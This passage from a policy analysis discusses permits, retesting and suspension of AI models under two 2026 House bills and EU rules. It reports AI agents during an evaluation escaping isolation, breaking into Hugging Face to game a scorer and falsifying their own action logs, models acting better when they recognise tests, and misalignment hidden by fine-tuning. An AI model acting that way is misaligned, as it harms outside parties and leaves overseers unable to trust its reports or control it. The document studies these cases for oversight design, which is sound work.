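| Every change voids the permit | Test Wren 3.2 and apply | June 2 | Attackers can use the flaw for three months, unless the developer switches Wren 3.1 off |
| Only changes above one third of the compute void it | Nothing more | March 3 | The patch has a side effect that nobody looked for |
| Changes inside an agreed plan keep it | Run the agreed tests, or apply if the plan doesn't cover the patch | March 4 or June 2 | An unexpected kind of attack falls outside the plan |
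| The holder judges | Test Wren 3.2, answer the questions and record the reasons | March 4 | A developer in a hurry answers too generously |

The developer could tighten its safety classifier on March 1 under any of these rules, if the permit let it improve safeguards without asking for approval. Anthropic fixed Fable 5 this way. Allowing such changes would make the strict rule less dangerous, but some problems are in the weights. OpenAI tried new instructions first and still had to replace the flattering version of GPT-4o.

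Another NRC rule, 10 CFR 50.54(x), lets a plant's operators depart from the license conditions in an emergency, when they must act immediately to protect the public and can see no adequate way to do so within those conditions. They must notify the NRC. A permit for AI could include a similar exception for safety patches, as long as the developer finished the tests soon afterwards.

### A rule based on retesting

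The best rule would require tests after every change to the weights, and the results would determine how much further review the new version needs. The regulator would set a margin for each serious danger, such as help with hacking or biological weapons, and the developer would have to keep the new version within every margin.

| Change | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier version that still has a permit | Notify the regulator | Nothing more |
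| Emergency safety patch | Run a short test for the flaw and the worst dangers, and notify the regulator | Finish the full tests within 14 days, or withdraw the patch |
| Fine-tune that stays within the margins | Run the full tests, then file the results and the new version's hash | The regulator repeats the tests on some versions |
| Fine-tune that goes outside a margin | Wait for the regulator's review | Meet any conditions the regulator sets |
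| Fresh training run, such as Wren 4 | Apply for a new permit | Meet the permit's conditions |

Under this rule, the hospital patch could go live on March 4, with full results due by March 18. The 14 days are only an example, since the right period depends on how long the full tests take. The regulator should compare each new version with the one it originally approved as well as with the one just before it. Otherwise a developer could make ten small changes for the worse, each within the margin, and end up with a model much worse than the one originally approved.

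This rule resembles the FAA's approach to aircraft, which judges whether a design change is major by its effect. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, suggests that EU guidance could likewise consider how far a modification alters a model's behavior. But in a report for the Commission's research center, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues point out that it is hard to decide how much behavioral change makes a new model, and call for experiments. For a permit, the regulator only has to decide how much more danger it will accept, and can ignore harmless changes in style.

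Routine tests need not be expensive. Schreiber and Goldstein used 240 prompts, collected three answers to each, and had another AI model score all 720. A developer could automate such a test and run it on every version, including the many that business customers create by fine-tuning Wren on their own data. But the scores are imprecise. Two AI models that graded the same 100 answers agreed only moderately well, so people should check results close to a margin.

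### What retesting could miss

Small tests can't rule out rare failures. If a model gives no bad answers in 720 tries, testers can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ 720, or 0.4 percent. In a chatbot with 10 million conversations a day, that could mean about 40,000 bad answers daily. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million tries without a bad answer. These estimates hold only if the test questions resemble what people ask.

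A fine-tuned model may also misbehave only in certain contexts. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their misaligned GPT-4o on just 120 examples of secure code, and it then gave almost no misaligned answers. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that this kind of repair can hide the problem. They fine-tuned models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models passed the standard tests but still gave misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the insecure-code training data, for instance when it asked for a reply formatted as Python code.

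Mixing bad data with good had a similar effect. When insecure code made up 20 percent of GPT-4o's fine-tuning data, fewer than 0.4 percent of its answers on the standard test were misaligned, but the figure rose to 22.3 percent when the prompt asked for the code format. The developer should therefore have to describe the data used in each fine-tune, so testers can write questions that resemble it.

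Looking inside the model may give an earlier warning. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the pattern linked to bad characters became noticeably stronger when only 5 percent of the fine-tuning data was bad, even though the ordinary test still found no misaligned answers. This method requires access to the weights, and it may not work for every model. *An Emergent Mirage* found only limited evidence that emergent misalignment leaves a stable internal signature.

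A model can also behave better because it recognizes a test. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during safety tests that it thought it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. If fine-tuning made Wren 3.2 better at spotting tests, its scores could improve while its behavior with real users stayed the same or got worse.

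Testers can make this less likely by building their questions from real conversations, with users' consent and after removing personal details. The developer could also release each version to a small share of users first and check whether it behaves as it did in the tests. It should have people or software look for specific harms in these users' conversations, because user ratings alone would have favored the flattering version of GPT-4o.

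## What should trigger a suspension?

A regulator should be able to suspend a model version before it hurts anyone, if tests or the model's behavior reveal a serious danger that a milder order would not stop. The two House bills from July 2026 would allow this only in some cases, because the AI Kill Switch Act requires an incident first and the FRONTIER Act requires a risk of catastrophe. Neither bill would let officials suspend a model because its developer had misled the government, which was one of the reasons California suspended Cruise's permits.

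### Five kinds of trigger

A trigger is useful only if a regulator can show that it has occurred, and the company whose permit would be suspended often holds the evidence.

| Trigger | Example | Evidence needed | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual harm | Wren 3.1 recommends a fatal dose of a drug | Proof of the death and a copy of the conversation | Hospitals and police know about the death, and the developer has the conversation |
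| Dangerous capability or weakness | A tester gets Wren 3.1 to write a working attack on a hospital network | The prompts, and a test that others can repeat | The developer, government testers, outside researchers or rivals |
| Loss of control | Wren 3.1 escapes from a test and attacks another company | Records of what the model did | The developer and the company it attacked |
| Breach of permit conditions | The developer switches off a required classifier | Server settings, hashes and logs | The developer, unless an inspector checks |
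| False or missing report | The developer leaves a failed test out of its application | The report and the facts it omits | Employees, other agencies or victims |

A weakness is the easiest of these to confirm, because the regulator can run the same prompts itself. It is also the easiest to overreact to, since no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak. Actual harm is difficult to trace to the model. A patient might have found the same dose on a website, or misread a correct answer. Establishing the cause could take months, so an emergency suspension should require only a plausible link and a fault that testers can reproduce.

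Breaches are easy to prove if the permit is precise. An inspector can quickly check whether a classifier blocks the required 99 percent of a fixed set of requests, but could argue for weeks about whether safeguards are "adequate". False reports tend to be discovered by luck. For example, the DMV learned that Cruise's car had dragged a pedestrian because another agency had seen the full video.

### How the two bills define danger

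The AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act differ in how much harm they require and in whether it must already have happened.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| When officials can act | After a "covered incident" has occurred | When a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Deaths and injuries | At least 10 deaths | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
| Financial harm | At least $100 million in economic damages | More than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it |
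| How the harm must arise | From conduct that the developer or operator did not intend | From a single incident in which the model helps with a weapon in ways not publicly available, evades control, or commits a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight |
| Triggers that require no deaths or damage | Resisting a lawful shutdown, hiding something from a monitor, or a "loss-of-control scenario" | A large enough risk of the harm above |
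| Behavior during tests | Excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing" | No exclusion for suspensions |

The AI Kill Switch Act covers more than its death toll suggests. It defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples are serious, such as a model that changes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights, but the list is open-ended. Read literally, the definition could cover a coding assistant that deletes a file without being asked. However, officials would have to choose a "proportionate" response, so they could not reasonably shut down a model over one lost file.

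The FRONTIER Act also uses "imminent" in a looser sense than usual. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of the harm in the table. A risk that exists now may therefore count as imminent even if the disaster is a year away. A judge might still expect something more urgent, because Congress would have chosen the word "imminent". The bill sets no minimum probability for the disaster, so officials and developers could disagree about whether a one-in-1,000 chance is "material".

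Both definitions fit a single disaster better than harm spread across many incidents. Suppose Wren 3.1 gives bad dosage advice in thousands of separate conversations and seriously injures 60 people. The FRONTIER Act would probably not apply, because the injuries did not come from a single incident and bad medical advice is not among the causes it lists. The AI Kill Switch Act would not apply unless at least 10 people died, and it has no rule on whether deaths in separate conversations can be added together. A widely used chatbot is more likely to cause scattered harm like this than a single catastrophe, so the trigger for suspending a version's permit should be based on the total harm from the same fault.

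Breaking the reporting rules could lead to fines under either bill. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, a developer that knowingly made a false statement in a required report on a new model could owe up to $1 million a day. But officials could not suspend the model for that reason alone.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. An agent is a model that uses tools and can take many steps on its own. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent has to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof.

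METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack on Hugging Face with a researcher from Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate had set up a message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. They attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Agents often recognized that this was outside their assignment and did it anyway.

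According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model did most of the damage, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI had several warnings before the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on July 11. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found instances of forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A trigger for loss of control could therefore have applied about six weeks before the break-in if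 OpenAI had understood what its staff saw and been required to report it.

METR's investigation also shows how hard it is to gather evidence about a loss of control. OpenAI gave the three researchers about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that the researchers had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents they described as often unreliable. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, the agents under investigation had falsified part of the record of their own actions, though the researchers saw only small-scale cases. A regulator should therefore compare the developer's logs with the victim's. METR published its findings on August 26, more than six weeks after the attack began, so an emergency order will have to rely on less thorough evidence.

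### Does the exclusion for testing apply?

The break-in began in an internal evaluation, and the AI Kill Switch Act excludes incidents during structured testing. HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* concluded that the episode would fall outside the law entirely. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* said only that the episode might not qualify.

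The drafters probably didn't have this case in mind. The bill's text is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026). The sponsors later cited the intrusion as an example of what the bill is meant to address.

There are good arguments against applying the exclusion. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment", and OpenAI had lost control of the environment. Hugging Face's servers were never part of the test. The agents also built their earlier message board and first reached the internet during training, which is arguably not testing. If training doesn't count as testing, a covered incident may already have occurred in May. Ted Lieu, the bill's sponsor, said it was meant for a model that has "gone rogue and escaped its guardrails" (Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*).

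OpenAI could answer that ExploitGym was "other structured testing", because the agents were still running as part of the evaluation when they attacked, and the bill neither defines that phrase nor limits it to controlled environments. The wording leaves enough doubt for a developer to contest an order in the middle of an emergency, even though it would be odd for Congress to exempt an attack on another company because it started as a test.

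Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reported that the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, would decide which incidents the bill covers. But the draft lets officials update only the definitions of covered companies and covered technology, so Congress would probably have to fix the exclusion for behavior in tests. Congress could limit it to behavior whose effects stay inside the test environment. Some exclusion is necessary because developers should look for dangerous behavior in tests and should not lose a model for finding it.

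The FRONTIER Act handles testing more carefully. A developer would have to report a loss of control within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred, even if it happened in a test. The bill excludes only deception that occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the break-in.

Suspending the model under that bill would have been harder. The agents committed a cyberattack without human oversight, as the definition requires, but published accounts don't suggest damage close to $1 billion. So officials would have had to argue that agents with administrator-level access to Hugging Face's systems could have gone on to cause a catastrophe. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add language on containing AI to the bill (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Lieu wants Congress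 to pass shutdown powers before its term ends in January (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

A version permit for released models would not have stopped the main attacker, because it was never released. The EU has a similar gap. Its duty to report serious incidents starts only when a company puts a model on the market, according to The Next Web. GPT-5.6 Sol would have had a permit, since it launched publicly on July 9. But the Sol agents ran without many of the safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's usual software and instructions can make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this evaluation. A regulator should have had the public version of Sol tested immediately, and suspended it only if the danger remained with those safeguards in place.

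### Cruise and Fable 5 under the same bills

Neither bill is aimed at driving software, but Cruise is still a useful test of their definitions.

| Case | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise's crash | Probably no suspension, because one person was injured and nobody died | No suspension, because one injury is far below the threshold |
| Fable 5 jailbreak | Probably no suspension, because officials cited no incident | No suspension on the published evidence |
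| Hugging Face break-in | Disputed, because of the exclusion for testing | A report would be due, but a suspension would require a risk of catastrophe |

Cruise's failure to mention the dragging would not have counted as concealment under Lieu's bill, which covers concealment by the AI, not by its maker. Officials also could not have used the FRONTIER Act by adding up expected future crashes, because each would be a separate incident. The thresholds in both bills are therefore far too high for the bills to replace California's permit rules.

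The Next Web reported that the sponsors of Lieu's bill also pointed to the Fable 5 jailbreak. The bill could cover that jailbreak only if a jailbroken model counts as pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, and that reading would make nearly every successful jailbreak a loss-of-control scenario.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the dispute over Fable 5 would have been about what information was already public. The bill doesn't count risks from information available in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). Anthropic's finding that GPT-5.5 could do the same would not have met this exclusion, because GPT-5.5 is itself a foundation model. Its statement that the vulnerabilities were already known would have helped its case more, if they were publicly known. Officials would also have had to show that the jailbreak created a risk of more than 50 casualties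 or $1 billion in damage.

### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic proposed a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale so that developers and governments could describe jailbreaks in the same terms. Assessors score each jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | What it measures | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | The output helps even experts |
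| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | One technique works for many attacks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work it takes to turn the technique into an attack | The user needs little skill with AI |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | The technique is already public |

The total gives a level from CJS-0 (none) to CJS-4 (critical), with low, medium and high in between. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the level, for instance if the developer has no quick fix, but can't lower it. A jailbreak with no capability gain is always CJS-0.

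Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else could would have been serious. Today the same jailbreak would be CJS-0 because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

This comparison with existing tools is sensible for a single jailbreak, since blocking one model achieves little if attackers can use another. But it could also let a whole industry avoid suspension. If five companies release models that can all find the same dangerous flaws, each can say that its own model adds nothing, so a regulator would need to assess all five together. Anthropic also has an interest in whether this comparison is used, because it says other models could do everything in Amazon's report, and the Fable 5 jailbreak would therefore probably score at or near zero.

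A permit could still use the scale to set deadlines. A developer might have 30 days to fix a low-level jailbreak, seven days for a medium one and 72 hours for a high one. For a critical jailbreak, it would have to block the affected capability immediately or face suspension. Government testers should assign the score and update it when circumstances change. A technique that a trusted researcher keeps secret gets a low score for discoverability, but the score would jump if someone posted it online. The scale covers only cybersecurity, so biology would need its own scale.

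### How many failures are too many?

A regulator could also suspend a model when severe failures become too frequent, though neither House bill provides for this. For example, if Wren 3.1's permit allows at most one severe failure per million sessions and reviewers find five in the million they check, the regulator could suspend it.

Bad luck is an unlikely explanation. If failures are independent and the true rate is exactly one per million, the chance of four or fewer is e⁻¹ × (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24), or 99.6 percent, so the chance of five or more is about 0.4 percent.

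Showing that a model is within the limit takes more data. As with retesting, 95 percent confidence requires about three million sessions with no severe failure, or about 4.7 million with one. A suspended model has no ordinary customers, so its developer would have to collect those sessions in tests or a small trial.

Repeated checks also make wrongful suspensions more likely. Suppose a regulator checks a model every week and suspends it after any failure, using a test that wrongly fails a compliant model 5 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, a compliant model has a 7 percent chance (0.95^52) of passing all 52 checks in a year, and a 93 percent chance of being wrongly suspended at least once. Requiring stronger evidence before suspending a model reduces these errors but can leave dangerous models in use.

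| Suspend if a weekly check finds | Chance of wrongly suspending a model exactly at the limit within a year | Chance each week of catching a model at five times the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more failures in 1 million sessions | 99% | 88% |
| 5 or more failures in 1 million sessions | 17% | 56% |
| 7 or more failures in 1 million sessions | 0.4% | 24% |
| 20 or more failures in 10 million sessions | 16% | Over 99.9% |

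Checking more sessions is the best way to improve the test. Wren's users might hold 10 million conversations in a day, so there are plenty of sessions to check, but somebody has to review them. An automated monitor that wrongly flags one harmless session in 10,000 would produce about 100 false alarms per million sessions. If the true failure rate is at the limit, those million sessions would contain only about one real failure. People should therefore confirm each flagged failure before it counts.

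Failures are also often not independent. If someone posts a jailbreak online, hundreds of people may copy it overnight, and the calculations above would greatly understate how often such bursts occur. The regulator should record both the total number of failures and how many different techniques caused them. A high count should start an urgent investigation, and the regulator should suspend the permit if reviewers confirm a continuing danger.

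### Would developers still report incidents?

A developer that expects to lose its permit after reporting an incident has a reason not to report incidents, or even look for them. Wijk and colleagues wrote that their report might similarly discourage developers from inviting outside investigators, and that this concern influenced some judgment calls in drafting, though they stood by their conclusions.

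US aviation regulators have dealt with this problem since 1976 through a confidential reporting system run by NASA. A pilot who reports an accidental violation to NASA within 10 days can usually avoid a license suspension, even if the FAA later learns of it another way. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

Denmark changed its law in 2001 to protect aviation staff who reported incidents and punish those who didn't. Its air traffic control company received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. The increase was too large to be explained by more dangerous flying, so staff must previously have left most incidents unreported. The penalties for not reporting may have helped as much as the protection for people who reported.

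Protection doesn't help if people don't recognize an incident. In 2012, US government inspectors found that hospital reporting systems had captured only about 14 percent of the events that harmed Medicare patients, mostly because staff did not think the events were reportable. OpenAI had a similar problem in May, when one team noticed the agents' behavior but the company did not understand what it meant. A permit should therefore list specific events that a developer must report, such as a model reaching the internet without permission.

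An AI developer should not get all the protections a pilot gets, because a developer earns money every day that a dangerous model stays on sale, while a pilot gains little from an honest mistake. The regulator could agree not to fine a developer that promptly reports an incident, but it must still be able to stop the model if the danger continues. A developer that hides an incident should face a fine and a wider suspension.

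The AI Kill Switch Act gives developers a reason not to report incidents. They would have 15 days to report a covered incident, but that kind of incident would also allow officials to order a shutdown. Voluntary disclosure could reduce a developer's fine but would not protect it from a shutdown order. The FRONTIER Act separates reporting from suspension by requiring confidential reports of many incidents that would not justify a suspension. Even its 72-hour deadline is slow for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which lasted about three days. The bill would let members of the public report incidents confidentially, but it would not protect employees whose companies punish them for doing so.

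### Choosing a response

Developers would have less to fear from reporting if most triggers led first to something milder than suspension. Both House bills allow this, and a permit could state the usual response to each trigger.

| Trigger | First response | Suspend if |
|---|---|---|
| Actual harm | Restrict the use that caused it and obtain the records | The fault could seriously hurt others despite the restriction |
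| Dangerous capability or weakness | Set a deadline based on severity | The weakness is critical and the developer can't block it, or the developer misses the deadline |
| Loss of control | Pause the activity immediately | The model has harmed outsiders, or the developer can't show that it has regained control |
| Breach of permit conditions | Order the developer to comply | The missing safeguard guards against a severe danger, or the developer doesn't restore it on time |
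| False or missing report | Recheck the evidence behind the permit | The regulator can no longer rely on the evidence that the model is safe |

Loss of control calls for the fastest response because agents can do a lot of damage while people investigate. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, whereas on June 27 the staff on call let the evaluation continue after an alert. A permit could require the new approach, so a developer would have to stop first and resume only after showing that it was safe.

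## What process is owed to a developer whose model is suspended?

A US regulator could probably suspend a dangerous model before hearing from its developer, if the developer could promptly challenge the suspension afterwards. The Supreme Court has let states suspend drivers' licenses and a racehorse trainer's license before a hearing. Of the two House bills from July 2026, the FRONTIER Act provides a hearing within weeks but keeps most challenges out of court until the hearing is over. The AI Kill Switch Act lets a developer go to court within days, but it provides no hearing and its orders have no end date.

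### When a regulator can suspend first

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking property without due process, meaning a fair procedure. Companies have this right too, and a license counts as property if the holder can lose it only for reasons set by law.

Courts decide how much procedure is fair using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing medical reports and his written answers, and he argued that they owed him a hearing first. The Supreme Court weighed how much he stood to lose, how likely a mistake was and whether a hearing would prevent it, and what earlier hearings would cost the public. It ruled against him, partly because medical reports are fairly reliable and he would receive the missed payments if he won later. A developer that won a later hearing would get its permit back but probably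 wouldn't recover its lost sales, so it has a stronger claim to a fast decision than Eldridge did.

The Court has applied similar reasoning to licenses. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), a girl rode her bicycle into a car driven by Paul Bell, a Georgia clergyman who served three rural communities. Her parents claimed $5,000. Georgia suspended the licenses of uninsured drivers after an accident unless they put up money to cover the claim, and it refused to consider whether Bell was at fault. The Court held that before suspending his license, the state had to give him a hearing on whether he was reasonably likely to owe anything. Georgia's aim was to secure payment, so no emergency justified suspending the license first.

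Massachusetts suspended Donald Montrym's driver's license for 90 days because he had refused a breath test after a drunk-driving arrest. In *Mackey v. Montrym* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld the suspension by five votes to four because the police had seen the refusal themselves, drunk drivers endanger lives, and Montrym could have had a hearing as soon as he handed in his license.

In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended John Barchi, a harness-racing trainer, for 15 days after his horse tested positive for a drug. The Supreme Court accepted that the test justified suspending him before a hearing. But it held that the suspension violated due process because state law set no deadline for the hearing and gave officials 30 days after it to decide, so Barchi could have served the whole suspension before anyone ruled on it.

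A jailbreak that government testers can repeat is much like the positive drug test, so a regulator could suspend Wren 3.1 immediately if the jailbreak were dangerous enough. A dispute over an unpaid permit fee is closer to Bell's case, so the regulator should hear the developer before suspending the model.

Developers may have weaker rights today because they hold no permits. The Supreme Court said in 1999 that the activity of doing business is not property, though a developer could reply that its weights are property. Customers are in a worse position. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Court held that residents of a Philadelphia nursing home had no constitutional right to a hearing before the government withdrew the home's certification. A hospital that relied on Wren would probably have no right to a hearing before Wren was suspended.

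### The right to fix the problem

If the permit were federal, the developer would also have a right under 5 U.S.C. 558(c). Before an agency starts proceedings to suspend or withdraw a license, it must tell the holder in writing what may justify the action and give them a chance to comply. The agency can skip these steps if the holder acted willfully or if public health, interest or safety requires it.

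Suppose Wren 3.1's permit requires its classifier to block 99 percent of a set of hacking requests, and an update accidentally lowers the rate to 97 percent. The regulator would normally have to let the developer repair the classifier before moving to suspend the permit. If the developer had turned the classifier off to save money, it would have no right to repair it first.

The public interest exception is broad enough to make the rule meaningless, so a permit law should require the regulator to explain in writing why it could not wait. Section 558(c) also protects a company from agency delay. If a permit has an end date and the holder applies for renewal on time, the old permit stays valid until the agency decides.

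Neither House bill creates a permit for models, so this statutory section would probably not apply to orders under either bill. Anthropic couldn't rely on it in June either, because the export-control statute exempts the Commerce Department from it and from the usual grounds for suing an agency.

### The timelines in the two House bills

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would have the commerce secretary start with a provisional order. Before issuing it, the secretary would have to give the developer notice and a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the secretary explains in writing that the danger is too imminent to do so. The order would take effect on delivery. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have to hold it and decide within 30 days of the request.

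A provisional order expires after 45 days or seven days after the hearing decision, whichever comes first. To keep the model offline, the secretary must replace the provisional order with a final order, which lasts 90 days. Each renewal lasts up to 90 days and needs a new finding based on current facts, but the bill doesn't limit the number of renewals.

Every order must state the conditions for lifting it. If the developer could remove the danger, the order must also describe how. The developer can apply to have the order lifted and must get an answer within 14 days. The secretary has to lift the order once its conditions are met or the danger has passed, so the secretary could not formally keep it in place to obtain promises about future models, such as the promises Anthropic made in June.

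The AI Kill Switch Act, also before the U.S. House of Representatives, provides much less procedure. A company has 48 hours to ask the homeland security secretary to reconsider a shutdown order. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request is considered denied. The company has 60 days from the order to ask the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, to review it. Asking for reconsideration doesn't pause the order, and the bill doesn't require the order to include conditions for lifting it.

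Suppose an agent running Wren 3.1 ignores its instructions and starts shutting down hospital computers, and that officials could act under either bill. At noon on March 1, they order Wren 3.1 taken offline without warning. The developer objects on the morning of March 3 and has a fix ready on March 10.

| Date | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | The provisional order takes effect | The order takes effect, and the developer must preserve the weights and notify users |
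| March 3 | The developer requests a hearing, eight days before the deadline | The developer requests reconsideration, hours before the deadline |
| March 4 | Congress must have a copy of the order by now | Congress must get a report, but the bill sets no date |
| March 8 | The hearing is still pending | If the secretary has not replied, the request fails |
| March 10 | The developer applies to have the order lifted because of the repair | The developer has a repair but no formal way to present it |
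| March 24 | The secretary must have answered the application | No deadline |
| April 2 | The secretary must have decided the hearing, and can issue a final order, which the developer can challenge in court | No deadline |
| April 9 | The provisional order ends if there is no final order | The order is still in force |
| April 30 | The final order is still in force | Last day to go to the D.C. Circuit |
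| July 1 | A final order from April 2 ends unless renewed | The order is still in force |

A good repair could bring Wren 3.1 back by March 24 under the FRONTIER Act. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the time for reconsideration would run out a week before the repair was ready, so the developer would have to rely on the secretary's goodwill or a judge.

The bills also have opposite rules for when an official fails to act. If the commerce secretary never issued a hearing decision, the provisional order would end on April 15, and the secretary could not issue a final order or reissue the provisional one on the same facts. If the homeland security secretary never replied, Wren 3.1 would stay off. The FRONTIER Act's rule is better because the official who wants the model stopped has to act on time to keep it stopped.

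The AI Kill Switch Act lets the developer go to court sooner. The developer could file on March 8 and ask the judges to pause the order. It might choose not to ask the agency to reconsider first, because the D.C. Circuit generally won't hear a company's challenge while such a request from the company is pending.

The FRONTIER Act bars courts from reviewing a provisional order until there is a final one. The only exception is for claims that this part of the act, or the secretary's structure or authority, is unconstitutional. A claim that the secretary was punishing a critic might not qualify. Worse, if the secretary let a provisional order run out, no court would ever examine the evidence for it. If Wren 3.1 earned $5 million a day, 45 days offline would lose its developer $225 million in revenue.

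The FRONTIER Act's hearing probably comes soon enough to satisfy the Constitution. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed a bank regulator up to 90 days to rule on its suspension of a bank president. But a grand jury had already indicted him, which gave some independent assurance that the charge was serious. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary, or a hearing officer the secretary chose, would judge the secretary's own order. The AI Kill Switch Act is more vulnerable to a challenge based on *Barry v. Barchi*, because it offers no hearing and sets no deadline for the court.

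A developer could not safely test an order by ignoring it. Violating a FRONTIER Act order could bring fines of up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could get up to ten years in prison. A company could not argue in the penalty case that a final order was invalid. The AI Kill Switch Act has no criminal penalties. It entitles a company to a hearing before a fine but not before or after a shutdown, even though the shutdown might cost far more.

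If Congress passed both bills as written, they would conflict. The FRONTIER Act would be the only route for restricting a model over an imminent catastrophic risk unless another law expressly referred to the FRONTIER Act, and the AI Kill Switch Act doesn't. A developer could therefore sue to block a homeland security order issued on that ground. These details may change, as Broadband Breakfast reported in late November that Trahan had published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, but no bill text had followed.

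### Secret evidence and the burden of proof

At a FRONTIER Act hearing, the secretary would have to show the developer all the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill doesn't define that phrase. In the federal rules for suspending contractors, it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a lower standard than showing that something is more likely true than not.

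A reasonable belief that a model is dangerous is enough to suspend it for a few weeks, when the alternative may be leaving a dangerous model running, but not enough for an order that the secretary can renew every 90 days without limit. A final order should require proof that the model is more likely than not dangerous. The court would not check this itself, because it could overturn a final order only if it was unlawful or "arbitrary, capricious". Judges applying that standard ask whether an official considered the evidence and gave sensible reasons, and don't decide for themselves whether Wren 3.1 is dangerous. The AI Kill Switch Act does not assign the burden of proof for shutdown orders or give the company a right to see the evidence.

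The FRONTIER Act's duty to share information has no exception for classified material. Suppose an intelligence agency learned from a spy that a foreign army was using Wren 3.1 to plan an attack on a power grid. Read literally, the bill would require the secretary either to reveal this to the developer or to act without relying on it.

In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), the president had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind-farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit held that the company was entitled to see and respond to the unclassified evidence behind the order, but not to see the classified evidence. A permit law could go further and let lawyers with security clearances examine the classified evidence on the developer's behalf.

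Most faults in a model don't require officials to withhold evidence from the developer. The evidence for a jailbreak, for example, is usually a set of prompts and answers, which the developer needs in order to fix the flaw. Officials may have good reason to keep a jailbreak secret from the public for a while, but rarely from the developer.

### The right to be heard in the EU

EU law normally requires the Commission to hear a developer before restricting its model. Article 94 of the AI Act applies a rule from EU product law that gives a company at least 10 working days to respond. If the matter is too urgent for that, the Commission must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and then promptly review the measure.

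In July, the European Commission adopted a regulation that gives developers further rights in cases that may end in a fine. The regulation entered into force on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*, reported that a March draft guaranteed only 14 days.

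The developer can see every document the findings mention, with business secrets removed. As a rule, only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts named by the developer can read the rest of the file unredacted, and they can't share it with the company. Neither the developer nor these advisers can see the Commission's internal documents. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes an October draft that would also give only outside advisers access to the file. These limits protect rivals and informants, but Wren's engineers, who know the model best, might be unable to answer evidence they can't read.

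These rights are weakest in an emergency. The July regulation sets no end date for an urgent measure that keeps a model off the market and no procedure for the developer to respond, so the developer would have to rely on Article 94. It would also normally have two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul the measure, but the measure would stay in force unless the court suspended it. A fixed end date like the FRONTIER Act's would be a useful addition.

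### Does stopping a model restrain speech?

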